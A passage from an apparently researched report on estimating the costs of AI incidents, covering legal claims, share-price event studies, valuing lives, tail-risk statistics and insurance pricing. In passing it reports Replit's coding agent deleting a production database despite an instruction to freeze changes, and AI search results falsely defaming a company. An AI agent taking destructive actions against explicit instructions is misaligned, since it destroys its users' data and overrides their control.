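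"Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime" concluded that society should spend less on prevention and more on catching criminals. But criminals may earn so little because the filters work, and their earnings might rise without them. The ratio of defence spending to criminal earnings can't settle this, because it doesn't show how much crime another dollar of defence prevents. The same problem arises with AI. If a hospital pays doctors to check every AI-written report and records few injuries, the checks may be wasteful, or they may be why there are few injuries.

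Indirect and defence costs also don't belong to any single incident. The total for a year is therefore

cost to society = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N + indirect losses + defence costs

where each X is now the direct loss from one incident. Multiplying the average incident cost by the number of incidents leaves out the last two terms, even if both numbers are perfect.

Nobody has measured those terms for AI, but *When AI Fails, What's Next?* offers a starting point by classifying the responses that the press reported after incidents. Depending on the database, 77–81% of the classified entries include a restriction or correction, a legal or regulatory step, a financial measure or a denial. The study gives no costs and did not check whether the responses happened. Some of these responses are not defence costs, since a fine is a transfer and a denial costs almost nothing.

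### Who loses, and who can claim

An AI system can harm a company that never chose to use it. Wolf River Electric (2025), a Minnesota solar installer, alleges in a complaint against Google that AI-generated search results falsely described it as being sued by the state's attorney general. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, the state had never sued the company, and none of the four sources Google cited mentioned it.

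The company's figures for its loss differ by a factor of more than 500. It lists $388,000 in cancelled contracts, with contract numbers and correspondence. In a letter served with the complaint, it put the damage for 2024 at $24.7 million, and in a June 2025 court disclosure it raised the estimate to $110–210 million. No court has confirmed any of these amounts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) explains that the January 2026 ruling dealt only with timing. Google had asked too late to move the case to federal court, so the judge sent it back to state court. He used the $24.7 million letter as proof that Google knew how much was at stake, and did not ask whether the figure was right.

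The $388,000 is revenue, which overstates the loss on these contracts because Wolf River didn't have to buy the panels it never installed. At an assumed profit margin of 20%, the lost profit would be about $78,000. If the customers then bought from competitors, much of that profit moved to other companies and society lost little. The documented contracts also leave out customers who saw the false result and never called, whose business would add to Wolf River's loss. The contracts are therefore a weak guide to the company's loss and an even weaker one to society's.

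Wolf River has a fairly strong claim because it can name people who believed the false statement. A Georgia court rejected a radio host's suit against OpenAI because the journalist who received ChatGPT's false answer had not believed it. Wolf River also has to prove only negligence because it is a private company, while a public figure has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The activist Robby Starbuck's case against Google survived a motion to dismiss in July 2026 (Claims Journal, 2026), but his allegations, like Wolf River's, remain unproven. A German court has ruled against Google. Connor reports for the broadcaster DW that the judges treated an AI overview as Google's own statement and ordered the company to stop spreading false claims. Google said it would appeal.

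Businesses that depend on another company's AI usually have a contract with that company, but it often limits what they can recover. When Replit's coding agent deleted a production database despite an instruction to freeze all changes, the customer could complain to Replit, but the customer's own clients would have had no contract with Replit. American courts generally don't compensate a business for a purely financial loss caused by a company it has no contract with. A retailer whose AI warehouse systems failed could claim on its insurance, but a supplier whose goods sat unsold as a result probably could not claim from anyone.

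Individuals who lose money to fraud often have a valid claim against someone they can't find. In January 2025 French television reported that a woman had lost €830,000 to criminals who used AI-generated pictures to pose as the actor Brad Pitt. Unless a bank or platform has to pay, such a loss stays with the victim. It may also disappear from the statistics. Anderson and colleagues suspected that British banks' reported card losses fell after 2008 partly because the banks were pushing more of the losses onto merchants and cardholders.

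The stolen sum can be a small part of the harm. Anderson and colleagues cite official British figures that put the average robbery victim's property loss at £109, with another £483 in health service costs, £1,011 in lost output and £3,048 in distress. The researchers leave distress out of their own cybercrime estimates because it is hard to measure and victims generally can't sue for it. An AI fraud database that records only bank transfers would also omit distress.

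When harm falls on the public at large, there may be no claimant. The Turkish news sites that lost most of their traffic after Google changed its search algorithms could try to prove lost advertising revenue. Their readers also lost something, but none could show a separate injury.

| Who bears the loss | Case | Can it become a claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Wolf River Electric | Yes, if customers believed the false statement and left |
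| Business customer | Replit's deleted database | Yes, up to the limit in the contract |
| Business further downstream | Suppliers of the retailer | Rarely |
| Fraud victim | The false Brad Pitt | In principle, but the offender is hard to find |
| Public at large | Readers of Turkish news sites | Almost never |

### What a fall in the share price measures

Share prices might seem to offer a way around missing claims, because investors react to an incident long before a court does. An event study measures that reaction by subtracting the return that the share would normally have had. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the usual formula:

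ARᵢₜ = Rᵢₜ − αᵢ − βᵢ × Rₘₜ

Here Rᵢₜ is the return on company i's share on day t, Rₘₜ is the return on the whole market, and ARᵢₜ is the abnormal return. The coefficient β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average return on days when the market doesn't move. Analysts estimate both by regression on about a year of daily returns, ending two days before the event. They then add up the abnormal returns over a few days around the event.

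Suppose a company worth $500 billion has an α of zero and a β of 1.2. On the day of an incident, its share price falls by 4% and the market falls by 1%. The abnormal return is −4% + 1.2% = −2.8%, a loss of $14 billion in market value.

Event studies are far too coarse for most incidents. If a $500 billion company's abnormal return typically varies by 1.5% from day to day, its value moves by $7.5 billion even without an incident. A $100 million settlement is 0.02% of its value. Averaging 100 similar incidents would reduce the noise to 0.15%, still more than seven times the effect. Event studies work best for large incidents at small listed companies and can't be used for companies without listed shares.

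Share prices seem to respond to how surprising an AI incident is as well as how much damage it does. *Whose Risks Count?* cites a study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that share prices react less to an incident if the company had already disclosed the AI risk involved. Investors may have allowed for the risk beforehand, or companies that disclose risks may handle them better. If the first explanation is right, two incidents that harmed victims equally could produce very different falls in price, and the smaller fall would not be evidence of less harm.

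Share prices can also fall without any incident. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) studied how shares reacted to news about AI capabilities. Around one announcement in February 2026, shares fell most sharply among companies whose revenue AI threatened most directly. Trading volume roughly doubled for both service vendors and the comparison group, so attention alone did not explain the falls. The study is exploratory, but it shows why market value is a poor measure of social loss. If AI lets customers buy the same service for less, the vendor's shareholders lose but its customers gain.

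Falls in market value after real incidents have the same problem. Of the $14 billion above, $2 billion might be for expected settlements, $9 billion for profits that move to competitors, and $3 billion for repairs. Only the repairs are clearly a cost to society. Adding the later settlements to the $14 billion would count them twice and still leave out the victims' uncompensated losses.

Investors may not react to those losses. In a 2017 study of British regulatory fines, on which *Quantitative Methods in Finance* models its own exercise, John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found that companies lost about nine times the fine in market value when they had wronged customers or investors. They found no reputational loss when the victims were third parties. Unlike customers and investors, bystanders have no business to take elsewhere. If AI incidents follow the same pattern, share prices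 will be least informative about the losses that are missing from the claims data.

### Harms without a market price

Deaths have no market price, but people regularly pay to make them less likely. Economists use such choices to calculate the value of a statistical life:

value of a statistical life = willingness to pay / reduction in the risk of death

If 100,000 people would each pay $130 for a measure that lowers their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation has used roughly this value for preventing a death in recent years. Economists infer willingness to pay from surveys or from real choices, such as workers taking dangerous jobs for extra wages.

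The method used to value deaths can substantially change a disaster's estimated cost. Trout and colleagues put the loss of life on 11 September 2001 at $14 billion in 2026 dollars, or about $4.7 million for each of the 2,977 victims. Valuing each life at $13 million would bring the total to $39 billion.

The value of a statistical life reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks spread over many people, so it doesn't measure what a particular life is worth or what a court should award a family. It rises with income because richer people can pay more for safety. Governments usually apply one value to everybody so that poorer people's lives don't count for less. The method is still defensible for AI systems that cause physical injury, because people face similar risks from cars and medicines and their choices about those risks are well studied.

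Discrimination is much harder to value. Suppose a hiring model wrongly rejects 1,000 women, and each loses $4,000 in wages because she needs another month to find work. Together they lose $4 million. But the employer hired 1,000 other people, whose gains could offset most of that, so an ordinary social accounting would show almost no loss. Most people would still call this a serious wrong. Asking the women what they would pay to avoid discrimination is an even worse measure, because it assumes they have to buy fair treatment. Adding up everyone's willingness to pay would also mean counting what prejudiced people would pay to keep the discrimination.

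Damage to public debate is also hard to value by survey, because people who have believed false reports don't know what accurate ones would have been worth to them, and their answers already reflect the harm. Survey answers also vary too little with the size of a harm. When William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans in the early 1990s what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Questions about 2,000 and 200,000 people misled by a chatbot could easily get similar results.

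Analysts should put a monetary value on the parts of a harm that can reasonably be priced, such as lost wages or the cost of correcting a record, and report the rest in its own units, such as the number of people wrongly rejected. This makes the total less tidy, but it keeps readers from mistaking an arbitrary survey answer for a measured loss. Economists can reply that regulators usually count an unpriced harm as zero when they compare costs and benefits. That danger is real, but a made-up price doesn't remove it.

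### From $100 billion of damage to trillions in lost output

The largest indirect loss anyone has proposed for an AI incident is a recession. Trout and colleagues argue that a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce American GDP by several trillion dollars over five years, as insurers withdrew cover, businesses stopped adopting AI, regulators clamped down and investors pulled out.

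A loss of $3 trillion is not absurdly large. Trout and colleagues take American GDP as $30 trillion with 2% annual growth, which adds up to about $160 trillion over five years. Losing $3 trillion would mean output almost 2% lower than expected throughout that period. But $3 trillion is also 30 times the direct damage, and that multiplier needs support.

Anderson and colleagues use the 11 September attacks as their main precedent. They put the total loss at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, about 2.7 times the direct loss of $56 billion in lives and property. At the same ratio, a disaster with $100 billion in direct losses would cause $270 billion in total losses, less than a tenth of $3 trillion. They also cite a 2008 estimate that the United States had already spent over $3 trillion on defence and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. But that money paid for a political response, and an AI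 accident would not necessarily provoke a similar one.

The other figures in the report by Trout and colleagues allow two further checks. Technology companies were due to spend about $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could raise American GDP by up to 5.4% over ten years. The calculations below assume that this gain builds up evenly.

| What happens | Loss over five years |
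|---|---|
| Total loss follows the ratio of 11 September | $0.27 trillion |
| AI investment halves and no other spending replaces it | $1 trillion |
| AI adds nothing to productivity for five years | $2.6 trillion |

A loss of several trillion dollars is possible, but it would require AI adoption to stop almost completely for years, or a wider financial crisis. The weakest step is the assumption that a single disaster would cause such a stop, since many companies could switch to another model if one proved defective. Trout and colleagues take the scale of the loss from studies of cyber catastrophes and admit that the exact mechanism is hard to predict. They also apply the estimate to the United States in their summary but to North America and Europe in the body of the report. Insurance problems alone would probably not cause a loss that large, since they estimate that a slow failure of the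 AI insurance market would cost $200 billion over a decade.

There are also arguments on their side. The government intervened to restore terrorism insurance after 2001, so the ratio of 2.7 already reflects that intervention. The American economy also depends heavily on AI investment, which by one estimate contributed more than a percentage point of growth in 2025. If AI shares are overpriced, a disaster could trigger a correction. Some of that correction would have happened anyway, so only the additional loss should count as a cost of the disaster.

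In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. AI did not cause the outage, but a defect in a widely used model might spread in the same way. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct loss to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover 10–20%. CyberCube, which models cyber risk, put insured losses worldwide at $0.4–1.5 billion. Neither estimate includes the time stranded passengers lost. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike, claiming losses of about $500 million, while CrowdStrike argued that their contract capped its liability at single-digit millions.

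A multiplier of 30 would have turned the $5.4 billion loss from the CrowdStrike outage into about $160 billion of lost output. No slowdown of that size followed, and American GDP grew at an annual rate of about 3% that quarter. Much of the business was only postponed, because travellers took later flights and shoppers came back the next day. This is good evidence against a fixed multiplier, but not against one that jumps once a disaster is large enough to frighten insurers and investors. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update within 78 minutes, and everybody soon knew what had gone wrong. If an AI model failed for reasons nobody understood, businesses might wait much longer before switching it back on.

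## Rare, very large losses

No AI incident on record has cost anywhere near $100 billion, so estimating the probability of such a disaster requires extrapolating from smaller losses. The result depends mostly on the tail index, and changing that index by a few tenths can turn a modest expected loss into an infinite one.

### Fitting a tail

An analyst first chooses a threshold u and sets aside every loss below it, because ordinary losses reveal little about extreme ones. If the k losses above the threshold follow a power law, the usual estimate of the tail index is the Hill estimator,

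a = k / Σ ln(xᵢ / u)

where each xᵢ is a loss above the threshold. The further the large losses lie above u, the larger the sum and the smaller the index. The standard error is roughly a/√k.

Suppose the threshold is $10 million and five losses exceed it, at $12, $15, $20, $30 and $50 million. The natural logarithms of each loss divided by the threshold add up to 3.99, so the index is 5/3.99 = 1.25. If somebody had mistyped the $50 million loss as $500 million, the sum would be 6.29 and the index 0.79.

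The first estimate implies a finite mean and the second an infinite one. At an index of exactly 1, losses ten times as large are ten times as rare, so losses between $100 million and $1 billion add as much to the mean as those between $10 million and $100 million. Every further tenfold band adds the same amount, which makes the mean infinite. Below 1, each larger band adds more than the one before. Even with every loss typed correctly, the standard error in this example is 0.56, so five losses are too few to tell which side of 1 the index is on.

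The main alternative is to fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts y by which losses exceed the threshold:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. For large y this behaves like a power law with index a = 1/ξ, so the mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more. A theorem in extreme value statistics justifies using this form by showing that, for most common distributions, the excesses over a threshold approach it as the threshold rises. Some researchers call ξ the tail index, so a published "tail index" of 0.8 implies a finite mean if it refers to ξ and an infinite mean if it refers to a.

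Both methods use only losses above a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the data include ordinary losses that don't follow the power law, and if it is too high, too few losses remain to estimate anything. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) tested 12 automatic ways of choosing the threshold and kept the two that did best in simulations. For accounts affected by negligent data leaks, one selected 2,055 incidents and gave an index of 0.38, while the other selected 27 and gave 0.74.

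### An expected loss that depends on the cap

Take a Pareto law with a minimum loss of 1, so that P(X > x) = x^(−a). If no loss can count for more than a cap c, the mean is

1 + (c^(1−a) − 1) / (1 − a)

or 1 + ln(c) when a is 1.

| Cap | Index 0.74 | Index 1 | Index 1.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.9 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 39 | 10.2 | 4.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 137 | 14.8 | 5.0 |
| None | Infinite | Infinite | 5.2 |

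The cap hardly affects the expected loss once it is high if the index is 1.24, but if the index is 0.74, raising the cap from 100 to 10,000 quadruples the expected loss, and raising it another hundredfold more than triples it.

Real losses have caps. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019) point out in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* that a breach can't be larger than the largest existing store of data. A company can't pay out more than it owns, although its victims can lose more. The true mean is therefore finite, but when the index is below 1, the cap determines it, so readers can't evaluate a published expected loss unless the analyst also states the cap.

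A low index also undermines risk pooling. When the index a is below 1, the typical total of n independent losses grows in proportion to n^(1/a). At an index of 0.74, an insurer that doubles its number of policies doubles its premiums but multiplies its typical total loss by about 2.6, at least until losses start to reach its caps.

### Do cyber losses have a finite mean?

Eling and colleagues concluded that they mostly don't. Their study used three databases: Advisen, the commercial collection behind several breach-cost studies; SAS OpRisk, which records operational losses above $100,000; and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (PRC), which counts stolen records. They preferred a regression of each loss's rank on its size to the Hill estimator, which gave values too low in their simulations.

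| Data | Incidents in the tail | Tail index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisen, malicious, dollars | 87 | 0.90 | 0.63–1.17 |
| Advisen, negligent, dollars | 34 | 0.64 | 0.33–0.94 |
| SAS, malicious, dollars | 67 | 0.97 | 0.64–1.29 |
| SAS, negligent, dollars | 43 | 1.15 | 0.66–1.64 |
| PRC, malicious, records | 572 | 0.43 | 0.38–0.48 |
| PRC, negligent, records | 1,218 | 0.50 | 0.46–0.54 |

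The evidence that losses have an infinite mean, which requires a tail index of 1 or less, is strong for the number of records breached. As a quick check, one in ten breaches of more than 10,000 records in Wheatley and colleagues' data exceeds a million. That threshold is 100 times higher, so 100^(−a) = 1/10, which gives a tail index a of 0.5. The evidence is much weaker for dollar losses. Three of the four estimates are below 1, but only one of the intervals excludes a finite mean.

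The number of records breached can have an infinite mean even when the dollar cost has a finite one. If cost is proportional to records^b, as in the breach-cost studies, the tail index for cost is the index for records divided by b. With those studies' exponent of 0.30, an index of 0.43 for records becomes 1.43 for dollars, which implies a finite mean. Wheatley and colleagues also cite an exponent of 0.76 for moderate breaches, which would give an index of 0.57 and an infinite mean.

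The main evidence for a finite mean comes from France. For *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) analysed 208,037 cybercrime complaints to the Gendarmerie Nationale, which polices rural areas and the outskirts of cities. About 61,000 of them stated a loss, with a median of €522. The researchers fitted a lognormal distribution to ordinary losses and a generalised Pareto distribution to the tail, using an algorithm that set the threshold at about €10,000. The tail index was 1.24, with a range of 1.21 to 1.26.

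Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the data. The French complaints are mostly from individuals, and 87% of those above €500 concern fraud. A scam victim can lose their savings and perhaps some borrowed money. The largest complaint was for €8.1 million. The 87 malicious incidents in Eling and colleagues' Advisen tail happened to organisations, and each cost more than $1 million. The two studies therefore cover different parts of the loss distribution and different kinds of victim, so both could be right.

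The estimated index also depends on the fitting method. When Dacorogna and colleagues fitted the same French tail by maximum likelihood, the standard technique, the index fell to 1.02, with a range of 0.97 to 1.08 that includes values implying an infinite mean. The Hill estimator gave 1.04. They prefer 1.24 because it follows the very largest losses more closely, and five other fits with different thresholds gave between 1.15 and 1.61. A finite mean is therefore likely for these complaints. But the narrow range around 1.24 reflects only how much the estimate changes when a tenth of the data is removed, and changing the method changes it about nine times as much.

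The largest recorded losses are also the least reliable. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2023) warn in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* that losses of $1 billion or more in Advisen are often rounded, and that some are court awards that nobody will pay in full. The French researchers checked their 1,100 largest complaints by hand. The most common mistake was a missing decimal point that turned €500.00 into €50,000.

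Peters and colleagues' remedy is a trimmed Hill estimator, which ignores the exact size of the largest losses. With one loss trimmed, it leaves out the largest and counts the second-largest twice. In the example with five losses, it gives 1.15 whether the largest loss is recorded as $50 million or $500 million. The drawback is that it ignores the exact size of the largest losses even when they are real disasters.

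Trimming losses from the data did not produce stable estimates, which suggests that a few bad records were not the whole problem. In the five industries with the most incidents, the index still changed with the number of losses trimmed, and so did the premium that a company with $1 billion in assets should be willing to pay. Depending on the method, cyber risk looked anything from affordable to uninsurable.

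Whether AI losses have a finite mean probably depends on who bears them. Deepfake scams against individuals resemble the French complaints, so it is reasonable to assume a finite mean for them. Failures at large companies resemble the Advisen cases, for which an infinite mean has not been ruled out.

### A $200 billion event every 206 years?

In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) studied events that hit many organisations at once. They used a language model to identify cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 that belonged to a shared event. They found more than 150 events with at least two victims each, covering over 5,000 claims. They call events that cost at least $1 billion "cats" and smaller ones "kittens".

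The researchers measured each event by its number of victims, weighted to allow for years with fewer claims. They couldn't use insured losses because these leave out amounts below the deductible and above the policy limit, and many open claims had only placeholder amounts. Victim count works reasonably well as a substitute. The period's four known catastrophes were all among the ten largest events by this measure, although the most expensive, the CrowdStrike outage, ranked third and another ranked seventh.

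The density of event sizes fell as x^(−1.74). The probability of exceeding x therefore falls as x^(−0.74), a tail index of 0.74, so events above a threshold ten times as large are 10^0.74 = 5.5 times rarer. To extrapolate, Henderson and colleagues resampled the events 10,000 times and refitted the curve each time.

| Size relative to the largest event | Average return period | Standard deviation |
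|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 times | 206 years | 621 years |

The largest event was the 2023 attack on users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program. If it cost $2 billion, an event 100 times as large would cost $200 billion and happen about once every 206 years. Henderson and colleagues consider such a loss manageable because five natural disasters in the past 20 years each cost more than $100 billion.

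The standard deviation of the 206-year estimate is three times its size, which suggests that the estimate is fragile. It is also an average of return periods, which understates the annual risk. Suppose two refits are equally plausible, and one gives a return period of 50 years and the other 950. Their annual probabilities are 2% and about 0.1%, which average just over 1%, or once in 95 years. Averaging the return periods instead gives 500 years, or an annual probability of only 0.2%. An insurer needs the average probability, so it should treat the $200 billion event as more likely than once in 206 years, even if it accepts every other assumption.

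The $2 billion starting point is also weak. It rounds up the highest estimate for any of the four catastrophes, $1.7 billion for CrowdStrike. If the calculation started from Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion for the same outage, the 206-year event would cost $540 billion.

Victim counts may also have a different tail from losses. If an event's cost grows in proportion to its number of victims, both have a tail index of 0.74. If cost grows only as the number of victims to the power 0.7, perhaps because the extra victims in the largest events are mostly small companies, losses have an index of 1.06 and a finite mean.

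A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, fitted the data slightly better than the power law, though the difference was not statistically significant. Henderson and colleagues kept the power law because they wanted a worst case. The choice has little effect on estimates within the range of the data but a large effect on estimates for bigger events. For example, across the largest 15 of 150 events, a lognormal whose natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 3 falls almost exactly like a power law with index 0.75. But an event 100 times as large as the largest of these is about 30 times rarer than it under the power law and 220 times rarer under the lognormal. If an event as large as the largest happens once every 4.2 years, one 100 times as large would happen about once in 130 years under the power law and once in 900 years under the lognormal.

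One argument for the milder curve is that companies' reactions limit the largest events. During NotPetya, a destructive cyberattack in 2017, companies that heard the news switched off their computers before the attack could reach them. But a catalogue of 24 cyber catastrophes contains nine events since 1998 that cost at least ten times as much as MOVEit, if MOVEit cost $1 billion, whereas the model predicts about one. Henderson and colleagues still consider their estimate plausible because most of those losses date from before 2005.

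### What hiding does to the tail

All these estimates describe recorded losses. The true tail can be heavier or lighter than the recorded one, depending on how the probability of reporting a loss changes with its size. If the true density is proportional to x^(−a−1) and the reporting probability to x^c, the recorded density is proportional to their product, x^(−(a−c)−1), so the recorded tail index is a − c instead of a.

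If every loss has the same chance of being recorded, c is zero and the estimated index is right, even if the record contains few losses. The tail looks too heavy when larger losses are more likely to be recorded (c is positive) and too light when companies hide their larger losses more often (c is negative). The table shows what the Hill estimator would give, with plenty of data, when the true index is 0.8.

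| How losses enter the record | Estimated index |
|---|---|
| One in five, whatever the size | 0.8 |
| Reporting probability doubles with each tenfold increase in size | 0.5 |
| Reporting probability halves with each tenfold increase in size | 1.1 |
| Insurer records losses above five times the threshold at that limit | 1.1 |
| Losses above five times the threshold stay secret | 1.6 |

In the last three rows, an analyst would conclude that the mean is finite when it isn't.

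Policy limits are the easiest of these problems to correct, provided the insurer marks the claims that reached the limit. The analyst keeps those claims in the sum of logarithms but leaves them out of k. In the example, 72% of the losses are below the limit, so multiplying the estimate of 1.10 by 0.72 brings it back to 0.8. This correction doesn't work for secret settlements because they aren't marked.

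If small losses are missing from the data, the analyst can study only losses large enough that nearly all of them become public. Wheatley and colleagues studied only breaches of more than 10,000 records, reasoning that large breaches are hard to suppress. Even so, Uber's breach of 57 million records in October 2016 did not become public until November 2017.

Eling and colleagues tested directly for this kind of bias. American states introduced breach-notification laws at different times, so if companies had been hiding certain kinds of breach, the recorded cases should have changed once a law took effect. The researchers compared the six months before and after in 17 states and found no clear pattern in losses, affected accounts or company size. This is reassuring about which breaches enter the database, but less so about the loss amounts, which are mostly missing and which the laws don't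 require companies to reveal.

Both biases probably affect data on AI incidents. The press ignores most small incidents, which makes the recorded tail too heavy at the lower end, while confidential settlements remove some of the largest amounts and make it too light at the top. Raising the threshold reduces the first bias but leaves the analyst with the losses that companies have the strongest reasons to hide. A sensible analyst would therefore fit the tail at several thresholds and treat a tail index that rises with the threshold as a possible sign of missing settlements, though a lognormal distribution would produce the same pattern.

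### Many losses from one model

A year's total can have a dangerous tail even if no single company suffers a large loss. Suppose 10,000 companies use AI agents, and each has a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. The expected total is $100 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is only about $10 million, and a $200 million year is practically impossible.

Suppose all the companies rely on one model, which has a 1% chance per year of a defect that affects every one of them. The expected annual loss is still $100 million, but the companies lose $10 billion about once in 100 years and nothing in the other years. If they are split evenly among three models that fail independently, each with the same 1% chance, a loss of about $3.3 billion occurs roughly once in 33 years.

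Three providers supply more than 80% of deployments, so the real market is closer to three shared models than to 10,000 independent systems. A single fault could therefore cause losses across many deployments at once, which is known as accumulation. Trout and colleagues contrast AI agents with employees, who can also be tricked but whose thinking can't be changed all at once by an update.

Even weak dependence matters. If the correlation between any two companies' losses is just 0.01, the standard deviation in the example rises from $10 million to $100 million. Signing up more companies doesn't help much. With 100,000 of them, the expected total and the standard deviation are both about $1 billion. If the losses were independent, the standard deviation would be $31 million.

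A real defect would rarely harm every customer. Companies give the same model different tools and permissions, so a flaw that deletes databases at one may be harmless at another, and a provider can often switch back to an earlier version. The share of deployments is also a poor measure of the money at stake, since a bank's payment agent and a shop's chatbot may each count as one deployment. Nobody has published the correlation between AI losses, and the example shows that an insurer would need to know it to within a fraction of a percentage point.

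Accumulation also affects how analysts should count incidents. A database can record a faulty model that harms 1,000 companies as one incident or as 1,000, and the Dutch benefits scandal can be counted either way too. Separate entries are better for pricing one company's insurance policy, but an analyst needs a single entry to estimate the chance of a very large annual total. A database that relies on separate news stories about each company will often not show that the losses are connected.

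### Why AI's own record can't settle the matter

Four years without a disaster are weak evidence that disasters are rare. If the annual probability p were constant, the chance of four years without a disaster would be (1 − p)⁴, which stays above 5% until p reaches 53%. The record since chatbots began to spread in late 2022 therefore can't rule out a disaster every other year on average, at the usual 95% confidence level.

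The record is even shorter when measured by use. If use grows by 350% a year, as Trout and colleagues estimate for 2023 to 2025, the latest year accounts for about 78% of all use so far. The systems have also changed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown security holes in every major operating system and browser. Losses from the chatbots of 2023 are no guide to what misuse of such a model would cost.

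There are also too few incidents with known costs to estimate the tail index precisely. Estimating an index near 1 to within 0.1 takes about 380 losses above the threshold. If the tail is the top 5% of incidents, that requires roughly 7,700 incidents with known costs, and the AI Incident Database may have about 50. The top tenth of those is five losses, which would give a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 1.9.

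More years of data will help only if the tail of the loss distribution stays the same. Researchers still disagree about whether it has done so in cyber risk, even with two decades of records. Wheatley and colleagues found that hacking breaches were becoming larger as well as more frequent, while Eling and colleagues found rapid growth in the number of malicious incidents but no significant change in their financial severity.

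An analyst can use a tail index from cyber risk instead, but the published values vary widely. About 1 in 5,200 losses above $10 million would exceed $10 billion with the French index of 1.24, compared with 1 in 83 with the 0.64 that Eling and colleagues found for negligent incidents in Advisen.

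## What insurance prices, limits and exclusions reveal

Insurers have to set premiums before several hundred large losses have occurred, and they lose money if a premium is too low. They also see claims that never become public, so their prices may contain information that incident databases lack. To use that information, an analyst has to separate the expected loss from everything else that goes into a price.

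### From a loss to a premium

An insurance policy usually has a deductible D, which the policyholder pays, and a limit L, which is the most the insurer will pay. For a loss of size x, the insurer pays

- nothing if x is below D
- x − D if x is between D and D + L
- L if x is above D + L

With a $25,000 deductible and a $1 million limit, the insurer pays nothing on a $20,000 loss, $75,000 on a $100,000 loss and $1 million on a $5 million loss. The price of the policy is

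premium = expected covered loss + expenses + risk loading + profit

The expected covered loss is the average payout per year. The risk loading compensates the insurer for the chance of a much larger payout. *Cyber-insurance pricing models* (Bardopoulos, 2025) describes several ways to set the loading, including in proportion to the variance of the payout.

Suppose one company has a 1% annual chance of a $1 million payout and another has a 0.1% chance of a $10 million payout. The expected annual payout is $10,000 for both. If the insurer adds a loading for risk equal to one ten-millionth of the payout's variance, the premium before expenses and profit is about $11,000 for the first company and $20,000 for the second. An analyst who mistook premiums for expected losses would think the second company's expected losses were almost twice the first's.

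*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives 40–60% as a typical target for the loss ratio, so, as a rule of thumb, expected losses make up about half of a premium.

### How two limits reveal a probability

Prices become more informative when an insurer offers the same company several limits. *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* (Woods, Moore and Simpson, 2021) reproduces part of a real price schedule for cyber liability insurance. A retailer with $50 million in revenue starts from a base rate of $5,225. The insurer multiplies this by 0.95 for a $25,000 deductible and by 1 for a $1 million limit, so the premium is $4,964. For a $2 million limit, the limit factor rises to 1.132 and the premium to $5,619.

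The extra $655 buys only the second million of cover, which the insurer pays out only if a loss exceeds $1.025 million. If premiums contained nothing but expected losses, the average chance of a loss reaching that layer would be

(5,619 − 4,964) / 1,000,000 = 0.066% per year

or about once in 1,500 years. The same calculation works for the schedule's other limits.

| Layer of cover | Price of the layer | Implied annual chance of a loss that large |
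|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | $4,016 | 0.80% |
| Next $500,000 | $948 | 0.19% |
| Second million | $655 | 0.066% |
| Third million | $561 | 0.056% |

If expected losses make up only half of each price, all four probabilities halve, but the shape of the distribution stays the same. A risk loading that grows with the limit distorts the shape by making large losses look more likely than the insurer believes they are.

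The effect may be large. One insurer in the study charges 56 times as much for a $1 billion limit as for a $1 million limit. If losses follow a power law with a tail index a below 1, the expected payout under a limit L grows roughly in proportion to L^(1−a), so these two prices imply an index of about 0.42. That is lower than all four of Eling and colleagues' estimates for dollar losses, and the risk loading could explain the difference.

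### The County Fair distribution

Woods and colleagues applied this idea to a whole market. American insurers in the "admitted" market have to file their price schedules with state regulators, and the filings are public. The researchers found 131 relevant filings in California. They excluded flat-rate products and policies for single industries, among others, and kept 26 schedules from 2008 to 2018. They then calculated 6,828 prices for a retailer with $50 million in revenue, one for every available combination of limit and deductible.

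The researchers then inferred a loss distribution from the prices. For each schedule, a computer program picked trial parameters for a distribution, calculated the expected payout at every limit and deductible, and compared the results with the filed prices. It then adjusted the parameters repeatedly to minimise the average percentage error. Of the six types of distribution the researchers tried, the gamma distribution, whose tail is lighter than a power law's, fitted 16 of the 26 schedules best. Its average error across all 26 was 22%.

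Finally, they averaged the best fits for the 26 schedules. The name refers to Francis Galton's finding that the combined guesses of visitors to a county fair gave a good estimate of an ox's weight.

The resulting distribution gives the retailer a 2.3% annual chance of a cyber liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million, and an expected loss of $428,000 a year. The 2.3% is much more reliable than the $428,000. Most of the schedules offer limits of $10 million or more, so those insurers had to price losses in that range. But 54% of the expected loss comes from losses of $1–10 billion, which appear in the distribution because of a single schedule with only 30 prices and no limit above $1 million. A retailer with $50 million in revenue could never pay a loss that large.

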